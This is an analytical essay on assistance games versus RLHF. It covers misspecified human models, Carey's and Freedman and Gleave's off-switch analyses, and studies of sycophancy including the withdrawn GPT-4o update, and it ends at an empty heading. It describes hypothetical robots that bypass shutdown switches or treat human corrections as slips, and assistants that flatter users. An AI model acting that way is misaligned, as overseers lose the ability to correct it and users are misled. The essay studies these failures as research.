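Rohin Shah, who made the case for the pie-baking robot, still considers assistance games a very good framework, but he doubts that training an assistant on one would make it reason like that robot.

Shah sees deep learning as a search through a huge number of possible programs for one that performs well on the training objective. The intelligence is in the program that the search finds. To get the safety benefits of assistance, that program would have to keep track of its uncertainty about what people want and reduce it by observing them. Developers don't write the program themselves, so they can't specify that it reasons this way. They can only constrain how it behaves on the inputs used in training. Many programs would behave as required on those inputs, but only some of them would reason like an ideal assistance solver. Shah says he would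 be keener on assistance games if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning, where designers can specify how the system reasons. He adds that trying to control which program the search finds leads to problems that other safety researchers are already working on.

Suppose every ambiguous request in the training data happens to be shorter than ten words. One program asks a question when it is unsure what the user wants, and another asks whenever the request is short. Both earn the same reward, so training on that reward won't favor the first. But when a real user sends a long, ambiguous request, only the first will ask.

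How much this weakens the case for assistance games depends on the claim. The claim that they would have prevented sycophancy or over-refusal is about behaviour. Flattery will become rarer if training rewards it less than honesty and real conversations resemble the training conversations, whether or not the assistant reasons about anyone's goal. Shah's argument also applies to RLHF, which rewards behaviour without determining how the assistant reasons. If both designs select behaviour and they reward different behaviour, they should produce different assistants.

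The argument weakens the claim, though, because real conversations may not resemble the training ones. When Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-playing simulator, it apparently became good at helping the simulator but no better at helping people.

AssistanceZero partly answers Shah, because its designers shaped part of the program. They trained its network to predict the hidden house, and the search relied on those predictions. But the assistant worked equally well without the search. Without it, the moves the network suggests may still depend on its predictions, but the design does not require this.

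Shah's argument is much stronger against the hope that assistance games would make far more capable systems safe. When a current assistant fails to ask about long requests, users complain and developers can add such requests to the training data. That doesn't help if the first failure does irreversible harm. Russell expects a machine to accept correction because it really is uncertain about what people want. A program that waited for approval throughout training for some other reason might not wait afterwards, and developers couldn't tell from its behavior in training which reason it had.

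### Chan's retrospective

Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games as an intern at Berkeley in 2017, concluded in 2026 that the mathematics had been too hard to apply to large models or complicated settings and had not been very fruitful as theory either. He said researchers had largely abandoned the formal study of reward learning, and for good reason. RLHF had become the default instead. He called it much cruder because no human acts alongside the assistant and it doesn't represent people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

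He had studied that last omission himself in his early research. CIRL assumes that the human knows $\theta$, but people often have to try something before they know whether they like it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who repeatedly faces the same few options without knowing how good each one is. Each time, the person suggests an option, and the robot picks either that one or another. Only the person then finds out how good the result was.

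A robot that mistakes early suggestions for settled preferences can repeat the mistake forever. Suppose a person values a canteen's soup at 5, has tried nothing else there, and suggests soup every day. If the robot always orders soup, the person will never discover the curry, which they would value at 8. Chan and colleagues proved that such mistakes are possible, and that with some kinds of human learner, a robot can avoid them by sometimes exploring on the person's behalf. They also showed that the people who do best on their own are not always the easiest to help, because a robot learns more from someone whose choices reveal what they have experienced.

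Even this simple game was hard to solve. The assistant needs a probability for each thing the person might currently believe about the options, rather than for each possible goal. Standard planning methods handled that badly, so Chan used PPO to train a neural network against a few simple simulated learners. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, he still thinks the central idea was good, but he worries that the setting was too simple to be interesting. He also finds it unclear how to build the idea into a practical algorithm, which the experiments with PPO didn't show even though they produced good policies. He would have preferred an experiment with data from real people, even in a toy setting.

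*Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a LessWrong discussion, contains similar complaints. One contributor, who likes CIRL, writes that nobody has a satisfactory model of how people's preferences relate to what a machine can observe, and that inference becomes impractical as the environment grows. The discussion also reports Richard Ngo's objection that a rule for learning a good goal is as hard to specify as a good goal, so the machine's uncertainty is a distraction. His point is serious for a machine that has to learn human values in general, but it matters less for the recipe for chat assistants, where developers write a goal for every training task and the judge can read it.

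The best reply on feasibility is that Chan's verdict is partly out of date. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had worked with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid. AssistanceZero could handle whole houses. The field is also more active than "largely abandoned" suggests. Shallow Review's list of recent research, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, includes AssistanceZero, the work of Emmons and colleagues, and several other papers. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* claims the first provably efficient learning methods for repeated games.

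However, some of this work supports Chan. The listing includes *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by researchers at Berkeley and Princeton, who say that working out people's intentions can be difficult in complex settings. Their assistant instead chooses actions that increase the human's influence over what happens, called empowerment, and it outperformed earlier methods on synthetic tests. The same listing includes *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which Anca Dragan co-wrote. So even some developers of assistance games are now looking for ways to help people without inferring $\theta$.

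None of this tells us whether an assistant trained in an assistance game would flatter its users, because how hard a design is to build doesn't determine whether it prevents a failure. But Chan's verdict does bear on whether developers had a choice. The recipe of Laidlaw and colleagues needs language models that can play users and judge results. Chan dates the first models that could imitate human writing competently to about 2022, the year in which Ouyang and colleagues published their method. If so, the developers of the first assistants had no workable assistance game to choose over RLHF. That is a good reason not to blame them, but it has no bearing on what developers should use now that such models exist.

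Chan's early research is more relevant to the failures than his verdict on the field. The recipe for chat assistants simulates a user who has a fixed task and knows what they want throughout, so the assistant would never practise with someone who is still deciding. If a user asked for help with a business plan before choosing between fast growth and a steady income, the assistant might polish the first idea they mentioned. An ideal solver would avoid this because its human model would include people who are still learning what they want, but a trained policy would avoid it only if the developers had simulated such people.

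### Adding the ingredients one at a time

A middle view is that assistance games contain useful ingredients that developers can add to RLHF separately. Judging by Laidlaw and colleagues' complaints about RLHF, developers could score outcomes, score whole conversations instead of single answers, and represent uncertainty about the user's goal explicitly. They also observe that the version of GitHub Copilot that only completed code could not ask what an ambiguous task meant. Its interface had no place for a question, which developers can also change without adopting a new theory of training.

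Scoring by outcome is already common where a program can check the result, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This removes the human evaluator, who might be fooled by a persuasive wrong answer, although assistants can also exploit flaws in automatic graders. But the program checks only the problem as stated, while an assistance game scores the result against what the user wanted, which the request may not fully express. Automatic checking is also harder to apply to a letter of condolence, where the outcome depends on how the recipient feels.

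The other two ingredients work much better together than apart. Suppose again that a user pastes in a broken function, that the replies have the same values as before, and that there is a 75% chance the user wants an explanation. This time the assistant can also give a third kind of reply, a brief explanation with some code, which is worth 0.8 whichever the user wants.

| What the assistant takes into account | Length of the exchange | What it does | Value on average |
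|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely goal | One reply | Explains | 0.75 |
| Only the most likely goal | Several turns | Explains | 0.75 |
| The probability of each goal | One reply | Does a little of both | 0.80 |
| The probability of each goal | Several turns | Asks, then gives the right reply | 0.90 |

An assistant with no uncertainty gains nothing from a longer conversation, because it has no reason to ask a question. With uncertainty alone, the assistant hedges and gains 0.05. With both uncertainty and a longer conversation, it asks the question and gains 0.15. A developer who tested the two changes separately might conclude that neither helped much.

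These figures are for assistants that plan with explicit probabilities. A neural network could learn to ask questions without computing such probabilities, if it trained on many simulated users who made similar requests but had different goals, and if the reward came at the end of each conversation. But a developer who set up training this way and scored the result against the user's hidden goal would be running an assistance game. The middle view and the case for assistance games then lead to the same training. They still differ on whether a developer who adopted only part of this setup would get most of the benefit.

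An experiment could settle this by training copies of one model with each ingredient alone and in combination, then measuring all four failures. It would also show how much of each failure remained no matter which ingredients the developers added. For example, some sycophancy might remain if the model had learned it from its original training text. The studies of chat assistants described so far did not run such an experiment.

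## When the assistant's model of the human is wrong

An ideal assistance solver has a correct model of the human by definition. Developers who train a real assistant have to build that model, most obviously from data on what people do. But no amount of such data can determine what people want, and an assistant with a wrong model can become very confident in the wrong goal.

### Goals and biases that predict the same behaviour

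Suppose a programmer asks an assistant for a series of small functions. Each time, the assistant offers to write tests as well, and the programmer declines. The programmer may want reliable software but overestimate how good untested code is, or may want a quick prototype, for which tests would be a waste of time. If both kinds of programmer decline the offer 90% of the time, Bayes' rule scales the probabilities of both goals by the same factor after each refusal, so an assistant that starts at 50% for each goal is still at 50% after a hundred refusals.

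Now suppose the assistant leaves overconfidence out of its model of the human and assumes that people who want reliable software decline tests only 10% of the time. One refusal raises its belief that the programmer wants a prototype from 50% to 90%. A second raises it to 98.8% and a third to 99.9%. The programmer behaves the same as before, so all of this confidence comes from the assistant's model.

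Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, such as the trivial one that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

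Choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well doesn't work here either, because any sensible explanation of someone's behaviour has a reversed version that is about as simple. In the reversed version, the person wants the opposite and always chooses what serves their goal worst. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and they add little more than two minus signs to the explanation. In the example, the reversed version would be a programmer who wants broken software and is bad at getting it.

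Some absurd explanations of a person's behavior are probably simpler than the sensible one. An observer could conclude that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that they value each thing they do for its own sake and never make mistakes. A sensible explanation has to separate what the person wants from their biases, so it must record how large each bias is and how it varies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture.

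People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. The paper attributes this to shared assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which goals and mistakes are likely. A language model trained on human writing has presumably picked up many of these assumptions, so the problem is less severe for a chat assistant than for a robot that starts from nothing. Asking questions can also help. If the assistant asked the overconfident programmer whether the code has to be reliable, the programmer would probably say yes. To learn from that answer, the assistant has to assume that people usually know whether they need reliable code, which is much safer than assuming they never overestimate their code.

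### An error that removes the reason to obey

A wrong model of the human can also stop the assistant from asking a clarifying question. In the earlier example, asking was worthwhile only if the chance of a wrong reply was above 10%. With the same values here, an assistant that allows for overconfidence still puts that chance at 50%, so it should ask the programmer what the code is for. The assistant with the wrong model puts it at 10% after one refusal and has no reason to ask after two.

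Correction then has little effect. Suppose that after two refusals the programmer complains that the code has to be reliable, and that, under the assistant's model, people say this 90% of the time when they mean it and 10% of the time when they don't. The complaint cuts the odds in favour of a prototype from 81 to 1 to 9 to 1. The assistant is still 90% sure that the programmer wants a prototype, so it treats the complaint as a slip.

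In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs a case in which no instruction can work. A robot chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is worth $2-52\theta$ to the human, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The human gives an order, which the robot treats as evidence about $\theta$. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates the value of the risky option as $2+52\theta$.

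| | If θ = 0 | If θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky option, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky option, value with the sign error | 2 | 54 |
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Shutting down after starting on the risky option | 0 | 0 |

A robot with the correct formula needs the human's order because the best choice depends on $\theta$. With the sign error, the risky option looks better in both columns. An order to avoid it might convince the robot that $\theta$ is 1, but that makes the risky option look even better. An order to shut down also fails, because the robot compares 0 for shutting down with 2 or 54 for continuing. The sign error coincides with $\theta=1$ in 5% of games, and the human loses 50 in each, or 2.5 per game on average. The other 95% of games can add at most 1.9 to the average, so the human would be better off without the robot.

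A hard-coded off switch solves part of the problem. If the robot always shuts down when told to, the human can order the safe option and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. That earns 1 when the formula is correct and 0 when it is not, for an average of 0.9. However, if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by bypassing the switch, it does so, because it expects the human to occasionally order a shutdown by mistake. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down instead of working. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would otherwise expect works if bypassing the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if bypassing it slightly increases that reward.

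A chat assistant doesn't look up a reward formula while it talks to a user, so the closest equivalent would be a faulty judge during training. A reversed sign would ruin RLHF too, so the example is not a reason to prefer RLHF. But it weakens the claim that uncertainty about goals makes a system accept correction. Though this robot was uncertain about $\theta$, the true value of the risky option at $\theta=1$ was not one of the two it considered. Carey concludes that obedience to a shutdown order should depend on one small, verified piece of code, not on the whole prior and reward function being right.

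A person can also lose control when nobody has made a programming error. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot are building one of two block structures and have two blocks left to place. One structure needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants the first structure puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that people simply build and never try to send signals, it reasons that someone who wanted the other structure would have made the same move half the time. Its belief in the right structure rises from $b$ to

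$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ was 30%, it is now 46%, and the robot puts its own block on top. If the person had started with a block on top instead, the robot would have become convinced that they wanted the other structure. Whenever $b$ starts below one third, the person cannot prevent the mistake.

### Three assumptions behind the off switch

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave find that the robot in the off-switch game may stop deferring to the human if the game lasts more than one round, the human makes mistakes, or getting feedback has a downside.

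Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one harmful and one useful, but does not know which is which. It proposes the harmful one, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly learns that this action is harmful, but the other action might be useful in the remaining 99 rounds, so the robot does better to stay on and propose it. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "switch off". An order to switch off then means that nothing else is worth trying either, so the robot has no reason to resist.

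Human mistakes are harder to deal with. If the robot knows that people wrongly order a shutdown 10% of the time, ignoring the order will sometimes be the better choice. People also find long plans harder to judge than single steps. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest having the human approve one small step at a time, but this requires a lot of feedback. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. When questions inconvenience the human, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. Still, the failures in these examples are fairly mild, because the robot usually waits or looks for more information and is unlikely to go ahead with an action the human has just rejected.

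A commenter on the post argued that the assumption of a rational human matters less than it seems, because a robot can cope with an irrational person if it knows exactly how they are irrational. The robot stops deferring when its human model or set of goals is wrong and it believes it has nothing more to learn. The programmer example supports this, because the assistant that allowed for overconfidence kept asking. Someone who replied agreed that the problem is severe, "for CIRL as well as for other reward modeling approaches", and favoured systems that remain uncertain about the human model.

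Uncertainty about its model of the programmer would have helped the assistant. If it had given equal weight to the model with overconfidence and the model without it, its belief that the code was a prototype would never have risen above two thirds, however many times the programmer declined tests. It would therefore have kept asking. But this works only if the assistant considers at least one model close to the truth.

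### How much a wrong model costs

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. Both use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the gap between the real person and the model. It is zero when the two give every action the same probability and grows as they differ.

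No gap between the model and the real person is small enough to be safe in every case. For any recorded set of actions in a task with continuous actions, there is a possible person who is almost identical to the model but whose goal is very far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two goals is more than half of the largest possible. The proof uses an invented person who departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, and real people are unlikely to be biased in this way.

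The encouraging result requires behaviour to respond smoothly to goals. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi\big)\right]$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true goal, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, $\pi^*$ is how the person behaves and $\tilde\pi$ is how the model predicts they will behave. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour reveals more about the goal. Halving the gap between model and person therefore halves the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues report that experiments with simulated biases and with real demonstrations also fit the hopeful view.

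The theorem doesn't cover the case of the programmer, though, because it assumes that a correct human model would be enough to identify the goal. It also limits only the error in the inferred reward, not the resulting harm. Hong and colleagues point out that in some environments, a small disagreement about rewards leads to a large difference in results.

Researchers commonly simplify by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random mistakes but no systematic ones. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that making this assumption about biased people did far more damage than any difference between biases. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

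Chan and colleagues measured the effect on the help people receive. In their experiments, a simulated person had 50 turns with four options. Each option had a fixed probability of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0, which the person had to discover. The researchers trained one assistant for each of five ways the person might learn, and another for a person who already knows the best option and only occasionally fails to choose it. The table shows how much each assistant changed the person's total reward.

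| How the simulated person learns | Assistant trained for this person | Assistant trained for someone who already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the option with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice that paid, switches after one that didn't | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
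| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the assistant that ignored learning was worse than no assistant. It made the same mistake as the robot that always ordered soup. In a related test, an observer that made the same assumption watched only five choices, and in three of the five cases its estimate of the options was worse afterward than before.

An assistant with a wrong model of the human sometimes still helped. The assistant trained for people who usually pick the option with the best record also helped the next three kinds of learner in the table. So a developer does need to know that users are learning, but may not need to know exactly how each one learns. All the people in these experiments were simulated, and their strategies were much simpler than a real person's.

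### Reading people as builders or as teachers

If some error is unavoidable, it helps to know which errors are safer. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare two assumptions. A literal human simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic human acts so as to teach the robot about it, like the person who made one paperclip and one staple. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, and the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic one. In any game with a common reward, each of these pairs earns at least as much as the pair below it:

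1. pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pedagogic robot

A robot with the correct model of its human does at least as well as one with the wrong model, because it is the best response to that human. With the literal robot, a pedagogic human does at least as well as a literal one, because the pedagogic human has adapted to that robot. So a robot that wrongly assumes its human is teaching does no better than one that fails to recognize that its human is teaching.

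Milli and Dragan checked this against data from sixty people who crossed a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or dangerous. In half the experiment, people were only trying to score points. The other participants knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. The pedagogic robot was significantly worse at inferring the colours from people who weren't teaching than the literal robot was with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, but not significantly so. This shortfall was only partly due to the 30% of would-be teachers who behaved more like the literal model.

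*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* disputes the conclusion, arguing that a robot that looks for signals responds more to what people do than a literal robot does, even when its model of them is inaccurate. In the paper's block-building example, the signal-reading robot understands the side block immediately, while the literal robot cannot be stopped. Both results can be true, because Milli and Dragan's ranking uses average payoffs over all goals, while the block example involves a person whose goal the robot had rated unlikely. But the evidence for the signal-reading robot comes from calculations with idealised players, whereas the evidence against it comes from real people. The literal reading looks like the safer default for an assistant with millions of users, many of whom never think about how it interprets them.

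### Eighteen recordings of people building houses

Laidlaw and colleagues assigned the goals in their Minecraft experiments, so they knew what each person wanted and didn't have to separate goals from biases. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, each of whom could see a transparent blueprint of the house. The person built alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half.

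The researchers compared eight human models. For two, they assumed that people act almost optimally and used the learning algorithms PPO and AlphaZero to find out how such people would build. Three others imitated the recordings, and the last three combined imitation with planning, a method called piKL. The researchers scored each model by cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action a real person took, so a lower score is better. They also measured how quickly each model built houses on its own.

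| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House complete after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Best imitation model | 1.89 | 41% |
| Chosen hybrid | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the action a person actually took. A score of 12.23 corresponds to about one in 200,000, which is worse than guessing at random among the game's 20,000 or so actions. The PPO model had also finished 96% of the house after five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. An assistant trained with such a partner would be learning to help users who behave unlike real people.

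The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built far too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the hybrid, which predicts almost as well and builds at nearly human speed. They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it for 100 games with each of the other models. In most pairings, the simulated human still needed fewer actions with the assistant's help, and the house was no less complete. The assistants trained with hybrids did best overall.

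Milli and Dragan prove that a human model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring goals, which is a theoretical reason not to choose a model by its predictions alone. In their example, an ambiguous action comes once from a person with goal A and twice from people with goal B. One model predicts actions better overall but treats the ambiguous action as equally likely from both groups, so seeing that action doesn't help identify the person's goal. The other overestimates how often people with goal B take the ambiguous action. It predicts their other actions badly, but it correctly treats B as the more likely goal when the ambiguous action appears. Testing assistants with other human models, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, comes closer to measuring how well they help.

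The best test had sixteen real players, and the chosen assistant helped them. So a few hours of recordings can produce a human model that is good enough for one game. But every player had a complete plan in front of them, and none was overconfident about it or still deciding what to build.

### Simulated users in conversation

Chat assistants are a harder case because users can write almost anything, and records of real conversations show what people wrote but not what they wanted. The clearest indication of how much this matters comes from an experiment by Suh and colleagues, in which people preferred the trained assistant only when the simulated user it trained with had been fine-tuned on real chats. This result measures the effects of the gap between simulated and real users, but it doesn't measure the gap itself.

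One likely difference is that a simulated user has the whole task description and can answer any question about it. Suppose that half of tasks like the letter to a landlord about a broken boiler include a legal deadline, and that real users remember to mention it 60% of the time when the assistant asks whether there is anything else. Simulated users always mention it, so the assistant learns that "no" means there is no deadline. With real users there is still a 29% chance of one after a "no", so the assistant should ask about deadlines directly. It doesn't learn to, because in training that question never revealed anything and only made the conversation longer.

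Fine-tuning on real chats can correct how simulated users write, but it doesn't necessarily correct the link between their messages and their goals. Suh and colleagues had to extract each user's intention from the conversation. If such a procedure wrongly recorded the overconfident programmer's goal as a prototype, the simulator could reproduce the programmer's messages perfectly, but the judge would be given the same wrong goal and would reward the assistant for untested code.

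Developers could give real people tasks to complete with an assistant, as in the Minecraft study, so that they know the goal behind each person's messages. They could then test whether a simulated user with a given goal behaves like a real person with the same goal, which they cannot do with ordinary chat records. This would cost more than using existing chats, and people may explain an assigned task more clearly than a problem of their own.

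### Whether RLHF is less exposed

RLHF also relies on a model of the human. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that evaluators tend to choose the better answer and that their mistakes are random. If the overconfident programmer worked as an evaluator and chose untested code over tested code 90% of the time, the reward model would score the untested code about 2.2 points higher. The score would not show that overconfidence might be the reason. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore applies to RLHF as much as to assistance games. The general idea of Hong and colleagues' theorem applies too, because the theorem concerns maximum likelihood estimates and developers fit reward models by maximum likelihood. However, a reward model that is a large neural network may not meet the theorem's smoothness condition.

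The human model in RLHF has to describe how people choose between finished answers, whereas an assistance game for chat needs a model of everything a user might say over a whole conversation, including replies to things that no assistant has said before. That leaves many more places for errors. An assistant trained to respond optimally to this model will also use every regularity in it, real or not, as the assistant did when it relied on simulated users to remember their deadlines.

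An error in RLHF's human model becomes part of the reward. If evaluators overrate something, the assistant gets more reward for producing more of it, and further training makes the problem worse. Bai and colleagues saw a sign of this when the scores from their two reward models began to diverge. In the assistance-game recipe for chat assistants, the judge scores the outcome against a written goal. If the simulated users are unrealistic but the written goals and the judge are sound, the assistant will misunderstand real people, but it gets no reward for results that fail to meet the goal. RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model is a partial safeguard, and developers could add the same penalty to assistance-game training.

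So a best response probably exploits errors about how users behave more than RLHF does, while RLHF is more vulnerable to errors about what evaluators' approval means. The experiments don't show which kind of error does more harm, since none of them trained both kinds of assistant on the same flawed model of people. In the simulations of Chan and colleagues, a wrong model often made assistance harmful. In the study by Suh and colleagues, an unrealistic simulator seems to have made the training useless without making the assistant less popular. The answer probably depends on the task. RLHF's errors look more dangerous for a long contract or a large program, where evaluators easily miss serious faults. An evaluator can see almost everything that matters in a birthday poem, so a simulated user adds a source of error for little benefit.

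## Sycophancy

If assistants flatter users because evaluators reward flattery, scoring them against the user's goal removes the cause. If they learned to flatter from pretraining text, an assistant trained by an assistance game starts with the same habit, and the training has to remove it. There is evidence for both explanations, partly because "sycophancy" covers more than one behaviour.

### What evaluators reward

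In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more when the user claimed to like it, and they often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

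To find out whether human feedback encourages sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's comparison data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6%.

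The reward model for Claude 2 did worse in a test with 266 misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe test, because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the workers could not look anything up. They were judging answers to someone else's misconception, so many of their mistakes probably came from being fooled rather than flattered.

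On average, the preference for agreement is weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

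The averages don't show how much the datasets differ when users make false claims about moral or personal matters. In those cases, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a reward model becomes more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe. This would help to explain the difference, but the datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't confirm the conjecture.

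### Sycophancy before RLHF

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF hardly changed this, but OpenAI's pretrained models showed almost no sycophancy in a later rerun of the experiment.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) resolves much of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 models from five families, including the pretrained version of each.

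In one test, the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model moved towards the suggested answer, and a claim from a professor moved it further than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training made some of these effects larger but almost never changed which of two sources had more influence. Much of the effect may not be deference, because just mentioning that B was one of the options moved the models at least half as far as the professor's claim did.

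In the other test, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or suggesting an alternative. The pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with later training gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained version, and the released models still gave up between 6% and 52% of the answers they had been most confident in.

Stages of training other than RLHF can also produce this second behaviour. In the Tülu 3 family, the version that gave in most often came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Training on preferences then made it give in less often. OLMo 2 gave in more often after every stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophancy in OLMo 3 to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a relative of RLHF that trains on pairs of preferred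 and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Imitating only the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. The model had learned mostly from the differences between the two answers in each pair, so a developer who read only the preferred answers could easily have missed the problem.

Recent pretrained models learned from a lot of text that earlier assistants wrote, so some of their sycophancy could come from those assistants' RLHF. That can't explain the 2022 results, which came from models trained before ChatGPT was released. It also doesn't fit well with a finding cited in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) that OLMo 2 began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. Ordinary text seems to be enough to teach a model that a recently suggested answer is likely to appear again.

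### How RLHF amplifies a habit

Shapira and colleagues show how the two explanations fit together. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the starting model flatters 20% of the time, flattering answers score 0.3 higher than honest ones, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^3$, or about 20, which takes them from 1 to 4 to about 5 to 1. The assistant now flatters 83% of the time. A model that never flattered would have stayed honest, because there would have been nothing to multiply, and if honest answers had scored higher, the same training would have made flattery rarer.

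The researchers tested this with public reward models. They took many questions that included a user's mistaken belief and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. When an assistant wrote several answers and kept the one with the highest score, it became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. This may be why optimising against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

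### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

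OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects. Still, the episode is the best evidence from a commercial product that rewarding approval can make an assistant more sycophantic. It is also evidence against blaming reinforcement learning in general, because the signal that had restrained sycophancy was also a reward.

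OpenAI's checks before the release failed for a related reason. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and it did well on the standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Testing whether users like a model has the same weakness as training on their ratings. A company that trained its assistant in an assistance game could make the same mistake if it chose which version to release based on user approval.

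### An honest review or a flattering one

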